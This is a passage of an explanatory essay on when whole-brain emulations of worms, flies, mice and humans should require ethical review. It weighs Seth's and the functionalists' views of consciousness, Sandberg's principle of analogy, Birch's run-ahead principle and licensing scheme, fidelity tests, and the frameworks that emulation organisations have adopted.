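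His positive proposal builds on his theory that feeling arises from regulating the body. He argues that this regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts. A computer does not maintain or rebuild itself in this way. Giving an emulation a virtual stomach or a simulated metabolism would only add a description of more of the biology.

He thinks consciousness is unlikely in conventional digital computers, and more plausible in artificial systems as they become more like brains or living things. He does not claim to have proved that software cannot be conscious.

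### The functionalist reply

The best-known reply is a thought experiment that David Chalmers and others have used, and Seth sets out its steps. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon part that gives exactly the same output for every input. The person's behaviour does not change, and their experience seems unlikely to change either. The surgeons continue until no living neurons remain. If consciousness has gone by the end, it must have faded or vanished while the person went on talking about it as before. Functionalists find that hard to believe, and conclude that silicon can support consciousness.

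Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on living cells, it will change as the cells are replaced, and the person might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that exact replacements are possible, because neurons also affect one another through their metabolism, electric fields and fine timing. If replacing the parts also changes the person's behaviour, the puzzle does not arise.

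Godfrey-Smith's objection has less force against a complete emulation than against surgically replacing neurons with silicon ones. A silicon neuron in a living brain would have to detect real nitric oxide all over its surface, whereas in an emulation the gas is another variable, which a modeller can include by using more computing time. Seth's main point remains, that a simulated gas may not do what a real one does. Functionalists can answer that simulation is sometimes enough. A computer that simulates a calculator really does add, and Seth agrees that computers play chess. The question is then whether experience is more like addition, which a simulation can perform, or more like rain, which it can only represent. Neither side has an experiment that would decide this.

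Functionalists can also object that an emulated person's reports of pain would come from a copy of the circuits that produce them in the original. If IIT is right, the same reports would be true of the original but false of the copy, even though the copied circuits work the same way. Defenders of IIT accept this and distinguish what a system does from what it is, as Seth also does when discussing consciousness.

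### What a gate can rest on

A board can require a review without deciding which theory of consciousness is correct. Birch describes global workspace theory and several others within R3 as computational functionalist theories, so his range of realistic positions already includes views on which software could be conscious. The main critics give reasons to doubt these views but don't disprove them. That is a fair basis for asking a team to explain its plans and precautions, but a much weaker one for banning the work, since a ban would protect nobody if Seth is right.

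The gate can depend on facts that both sides accept, such as which circuits the team has copied, at what fidelity, and from which animal. Once the model runs, the perturbation test can add to these facts. If an emulated brain responds to pulses as the living animal's does, the board has reason to apply stricter conditions. A low score should never release a project from review, for the same reasons that it wouldn't rule out protection for a sleeping mouse.

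The dispute also suggests a change of hardware as a trigger, which no other landmark covers. Some neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous systems, use physical units that send spikes to one another. For a functionalist, moving an emulation from an ordinary processor to such a chip changes nothing relevant to consciousness. For a defender of IIT, the move could raise Φ from almost nothing to a substantial value, if the physical connections on the chip matched those of the copied brain. Seth would also take the possibility of consciousness more seriously as the hardware came to resemble a brain, and even more so if a team replaced part of the model with living neurons. The team has to order the hardware before using it, so an inspector can find out about the change in advance.

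## The species copied: Sandberg's and Birch's proposals

Most of the landmarks so far require somebody to examine the model or watch it run, but every team knows which species' brain it is copying before it starts. Research law already treats mice differently from worms, so a review board could base its rules on the species and require the same permission for an emulated mouse as for a living one. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Nick Bostrom, proposed such a principle in 2014. Birch has since proposed a narrower one, together with a licensing scheme.

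### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Sandberg used to run neural network simulations. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he switched off his office computer one evening and realised that he was deleting a network. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

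Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a "principle of analogy". As quoted by BioEdge, the principle is that people should suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and "treat it correspondingly".

Sandberg uses "emulation" to mean a copy that shares the original brain's internal causal structure, according to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary from the journal's publisher. The copy will therefore have any function that depends only on that structure. If pain is such a function, a faithful copy of a mouse can feel pain. Sandberg does not claim to know that pain depends only on this structure, so the principle uses "could" rather than "does".

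He gives two kinds of reason for making this the default, one of which concerns the consequences of being wrong. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises his view as better safe than sorry, since nobody can know whether a simulated animal feels anything. A laboratory loses some time and some experiments if it protects an insentient program, but if it fails to protect a sentient one, it may hurt it thousands of times, because copies are so easy to make.

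The other reason is that researchers have motives for deciding that a simulation feels nothing. They wrote the program and tend to think they know all about it, although they have to run it to find out what it does. A welfare problem would also mean more work and awkward planning meetings. Sandberg adds that people find it painful to reclassify something they have filed under "does not matter morally".

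### Virtual painkillers

In remarks that MacSurfer carried, Sandberg imagines pinching a laboratory rat's tail. The rat squeals and runs away, and the rules on animal research are strict about such treatment. He then imagines pinching a simulated rat's tail while wearing virtual reality gloves. Under the principle of analogy, an experiment too painful to do on the laboratory rat is probably too painful to do on the simulated one.

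Sandberg also suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or building them without the systems that produce pain. A drug given to a living mouse spreads through the body and wears off, whereas an experimenter could set the strength of chosen synapses in an emulation to zero throughout the experiment, with no side effects. But the experimenter would need to know which synapses to choose. Cutting the input from the body's damage sensors would stop the pain of a pinched tail, but it would not stop fear, or pain that a faulty model generated internally. Silencing the circuits that make pain unpleasant would require a fuller map of them than anyone has for a mouse. Neither method would help in a study of pain itself.

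Sandberg thinks a virtual animal might be owed more than freedom from pain. According to Gizmodo, he has raised the issue of its quality of life, which for a mouse might mean company, shelter and something to do. The ethics of killing animals is harder to apply to emulations, because an experimenter can delete an emulated mouse and restore it from a saved file, or delete one copy while others run. Sandberg lists whether and when this is acceptable as open questions.

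The principle's weakness is that it gives a copy, however faithful, only as much protection as the original has. Even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates, so an emulated fly would inherit very little protection. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, though other rules cover laboratories with federal health funding. Birch raises the same objection to the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. He wants strong protection for both animals and artificial candidates for sentience, because equal treatment could otherwise leave both neglected.

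### Emulated worms, flies and mice

Birch became interested in emulation in 2014, when he read about OpenWorm, a project to reproduce the whole nervous system of *C. elegans* in software. Its team had connected an early version to a Lego robot. Sonar sensors triggered the model's touch neurons, and its motor neurons drove electric motors. Nobody had programmed any particular behaviour, but the robot stopped when something stimulated its nose and moved when something stimulated its food sensor.

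No full emulation has followed. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, repeats the critics' complaint that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Birch blames a shortage of money and, more fundamentally, the information missing from a connectome. For example, the worm steers towards a smell with the help of a single neuron. One part of the neuron's output fibre tracks the head's side-to-side movement, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. A point neuron, which is modelled without separate parts, cannot do this.

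Even a perfect digital worm would not be a sentience candidate on Birch's view, because the living worm is not one. He expects that success with the worm would lead to projects such as OpenDrosophila, OpenZebrafish and OpenMouse, which would copy animals that are all candidates. He would treat a copy as a candidate too if it showed the same behaviour that persuades people to treat the living animal as one. He accepts that sentience might depend on small-scale processes that the behaviour does not require, but thinks it would be wrong to gamble on that.

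Soon after his book appeared, Birch told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that sentience is more probable in the living animal than in its emulation. Researchers disagree about how detailed an emulation must be to be sentient. Reproducing the general type of computation might be enough, or the emulation might have to reproduce every process, down to those inside each neuron. Birch takes the first possibility seriously, so he would not exempt a coarse model just because it is coarse.

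Sandberg's principle applies from the first run. Birch's condition cannot be met until the emulation has run long enough to show behaviour, and probably not until many versions have failed. The condition also requires a body, and the digital sphinx showed that a trained controller can supply the behaviour. A bodiless copy of a mouse brain would show no behaviour, so it would fail Birch's test, although it might be in the position of a paralysed patient. His condition is a good reason to strengthen protection when a copy behaves like the animal, but a poor reason to withhold review until then.

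### The run-ahead principle

Birch's proposals for regulation avoid much of this difficulty because they apply to attempts. His run-ahead principle holds that the rules on developing sentient AI should always be stricter than current technology alone would justify, to account for credible future developments. Legislators move slowly and companies often work in secret, so the first artificial candidate for sentience could arrive before any public discussion of how to treat it.

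The principle does not settle how strict the rules should be. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial experience or "indirectly and knowingly" risks it. He fears people will create huge numbers of suffering minds, perhaps without noticing. Birch compares the idea to going back to the 1950s and stopping the intensive farming of fast-growing chickens before it spread. But he sees a problem with the word "knowingly". Few AI researchers believe they are risking artificial sentience, so the ban would apply to hardly anyone, yet they could still be reckless, like a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely. Without the word, the ban could cover most of the AI industry.

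A ban limited to the clearest routes to sentience would cover neuron-by-neuron emulation of any animal that is a candidate for sentience. Birch told 80,000 Hours that outlawing such work would be a mistake. Much brain research injures living animals or alters their genes, and an emulation could replace some of it with precise changes to software. Halting the emulations while the animal experiments continued would be inconsistent. According to Gizmodo, however, Sandberg has pointed out that scientists will probably need experiments on living animals to make the emulations accurate.

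Birch prefers licences. A company that tries to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so, would have to sign up to a code of good practice. He tentatively suggests four requirements:

- a written rationale that weighs the benefits, such as replacing animal experiments, against the risks;
- an independent panel to assess it;
- immediate publication of any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals;
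- openness about how many artificial candidates the work produces, and of what type.

His model is British animal research, where panel members see the plans but must keep them confidential. He wants citizens' assemblies to judge whether such measures are proportionate. Scientists would explain the range of opinion, and randomly chosen members of the public would weigh the values. A licence can require review of a fly project before it produces any flylike behaviour, which the behavioural condition cannot do.

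The run-ahead principle also affects when regulators should write the codes. If they wait for an emulated mouse before deciding how to treat one, the first mice will have no protection. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports Sandberg's prediction that emulators would begin with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, then move on to vertebrates such as mice. Emulated flies already run in virtual bodies and Eon Systems is planning a mouse, so a regulator who accepted the principle would be drafting the mouse code now.

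### From worm to human

The two approaches give different results for the animals that modellers most want to copy.

| Brain copied | Living animal's status for Birch | What treating the copy like the animal would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | investigation priority | almost no rules |
| Fruit fly | sentience candidate | few rules in most countries |
| Mouse | sentience candidate | in Britain, a licence, pain relief and limits on severity |
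| Human | sentient | consent, and the right to withdraw |

The two approaches have the same practical result for the worm, and a board might ask only for notice of the project. But applying Sandberg's principle through existing law would let a fly project go ahead almost unregulated, whereas Birch would want precautions for the living fly and probably for its copy.

Species alone does not always determine whether the law protects an animal. British law protects fish larvae only once they can feed themselves, which in zebrafish is about five days after fertilisation. Under an equivalent rule for emulations, a copy of a six-day-old larva would be covered but a copy of a four-day-old larva would not. A developmental landmark can be applied to a copy of a young animal's brain, provided that the team records the animal's age when it died.

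The analogy is most useful for mice, because laboratories already have forms, inspectors and pain scales for them. Counting them needs more thought. Suppose a team saves one emulated mouse in a waking state and starts 500 runs from that file, each with a simulated shock. One mouse died for the scan, but a cautious board would count 500 shocked mice and ask why 20 would not be enough. Philosophers would disagree about whether runs identical down to the last spike contained 500 experiences or one. The board could avoid the question by refusing identical repeats, which give the scientists no new information.

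For a human brain, the comparison is with research on people rather than on animals. A donor can agree to be scanned, but the emulation would be the experimental subject, and nobody can ask for its consent before starting it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest that an emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. They note that operators with different moral views might respond differently. A right to withdraw would offer little protection if it depended on the operator's opinions, so rules on stopping would have to exist before the first run.

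### How close a copy has to be

Linssen and Koene use "fidelity" to mean how closely an emulation's performance matches the original's, not how much biological detail the model keeps. They propose many tests to measure it. Some compare network activity, such as how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how synchronised the cells are, and how complex the response to a stimulus is. Others compare behaviour, using mazes, memory tasks, and tests of planning and language.

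They wrote with human uploads in mind. The aim is for the emulation to perform like the original person, not to score highly, so a person with dyslexia should become an emulation with dyslexia. The tests can also expose faults in the program. For instance, if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons can fire together when they should not, an error that fades as the steps get shorter.

Mice would need their own battery of tests, and the pass mark could be based on how much living mice vary. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 living mice take an average of 12 seconds to find a hidden platform in a tank of water, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. An emulated mouse that takes 15 seconds is well within the normal range. One that takes 30 seconds is six standard deviations slower than average, so something in the model is probably wrong.

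Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed battery of tests, that nobody knows which scores are good enough, and that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient to establish fidelity. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* similarly calls for wider criteria that include predicting neural activity, behaviour in a body and responses to perturbation. It recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, because researchers can already record from their whole brains. Standards for flies and larval fish may therefore arrive well before standards for mice.

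Scientists can use these tests to judge whether to trust a model, but the tests are much less suited to deciding when protection begins. A mouse that takes 30 seconds to find the platform may lack whatever produces experience, or it may be confused, half blind or in pain. If protection began only when a copy passed, the copies that performed worst would have no protection.

It would also not have begun anywhere so far because, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. A better trigger is the attempt to copy a particular animal's brain, with test results determining how strict the conditions become. That would cover hobbyists who download a fly connectome to play games, so the first stage's requirements would have to be light. Birch similarly says that covering many cases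 is less of a problem if the demands are moderate.

The Carboncopies Foundation is also building synthetic brains whose wiring and behaviour are known exactly, so that researchers can check reconstruction methods against them. A team could use such networks, which need not copy an animal, to find many of its errors before running an emulated fly or mouse.

### Parts, simplifications, short runs and damage

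Sandberg's wording refers to the original system, so a partial emulation should be compared with the corresponding part of the brain. An emulated cubic millimetre of mouse cortex corresponds to a cubic millimetre of living cortex, which laboratories keep alive as slices without concern for its welfare. An emulated midbrain and brainstem without a cortex corresponds to an animal that has lost its cortex, and such an animal may well be sentient according to the midbrain theories. Judging by the percentage of neurons emulated would give the wrong answer here, because the midbrain and brainstem are a small part of the mouse's brain.

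A team may simplify a model to save computing time or to make suffering less likely. On Birch's test, a simplified fly that still behaves like a fly has the fly's status. If it no longer behaves like one, the simplification may have removed its capacity for experience, or only its capacity to cope. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's worry that a flawed emulation might experience its own deficits. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-quality emulations of people could develop mental disorders not found in nature. A board could therefore start from the full animal's status and ask the team to name the mechanism it removed and explain why, on every realistic theory, its absence makes suffering less likely. Leaving out both the midbrain and the cortex of a mouse would meet that standard, but replacing branching neurons with point neurons would not, because it would mainly reassure theorists who think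 branches matter.

A trigger based on the animal copied would miss simulations that don't correspond to any species, such as CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's simulation of an infant. Sandberg has written that he worries about CyberChild, which had only 21 neurons in each region but linked many regions in a fairly complex network. He thought it more meaningful as an organism than a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons.

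A copy run for one second is still a copy of a mouse, and a second is long enough for an experience, because the brain responses linked to conscious perception in adults occur within a fraction of that time. If the modeller starts every neuron at rest, the first moments may be unlike anything in a mouse's life, because the activity has to settle. Starting from a state recorded in a living animal would avoid this, but no method yet records every neuron in a mouse. Boards could allow short test runs under a general permit that limits total simulated time. A thousand one-second runs add up to less than 17 minutes, while a team that wanted a thousand hours would have to apply again.

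Early emulations will often behave unlike any animal, with neurons that fall silent or fire in uncontrolled bursts. According to MacSurfer, Sandberg takes seizure-like activity as a sign that consciousness is absent. People do usually lose consciousness when a seizure involves the whole brain, but some stay aware during smaller ones. Birch is more cautious about lobsters and crayfish. Electrical stunning produces seizure-like activity in these animals and leaves them unresponsive for ten minutes to an hour, but he points out that nobody knows what the activity feels like or whether the unresponsive animals are unconscious.

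The damaged copy would also fail Birch's behavioural test, and it is the clearest case of that test missing an emulation that should trigger review. A laboratory that found a living mouse convulsing would treat it or kill it without first settling whether it was aware. An emulation is easier to deal with, because the team can stop the run, study the saved record, and restart only after fixing what went wrong. A rule written into the program would halt the model whenever its firing rates left the range recorded in living animals.

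### What the emulation organisations have adopted

As of late 2026, no emulation organisation appears to have adopted a binding trigger for ethical review. The most developed public effort is Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, which the foundation describes as a living document open to comment. Its public summary covers four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The summary calls for oversight before the technology matures, but names no landmark, animal or stage at which a project must stop for permission. It mainly addresses questions about human emulation, such as whether a copy is the same individual and who will be able to afford one.

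Linssen and Koene, who work at the foundation, go a little further and recommend legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of tests. They want rules on minimum fidelity to protect emulated people as human rights laws protect the living. Their proposals concern the quality of the copy more than the timing of review.

Eon Systems has said that it is drafting a framework for judging fidelity, but it does not seem to have published one. The company's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* lists Sandberg as an adviser, though this does not commit the company to his principle. It describes its virtual fly as very much a work in progress.

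*Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that protecting conscious emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. At present, protection is left almost entirely to individuals. Birch described the field to 80,000 Hours as an unregulated free-for-all, and a team that wanted to emulate a mouse in late 2026 would have had to decide for itself whether to consult anyone.
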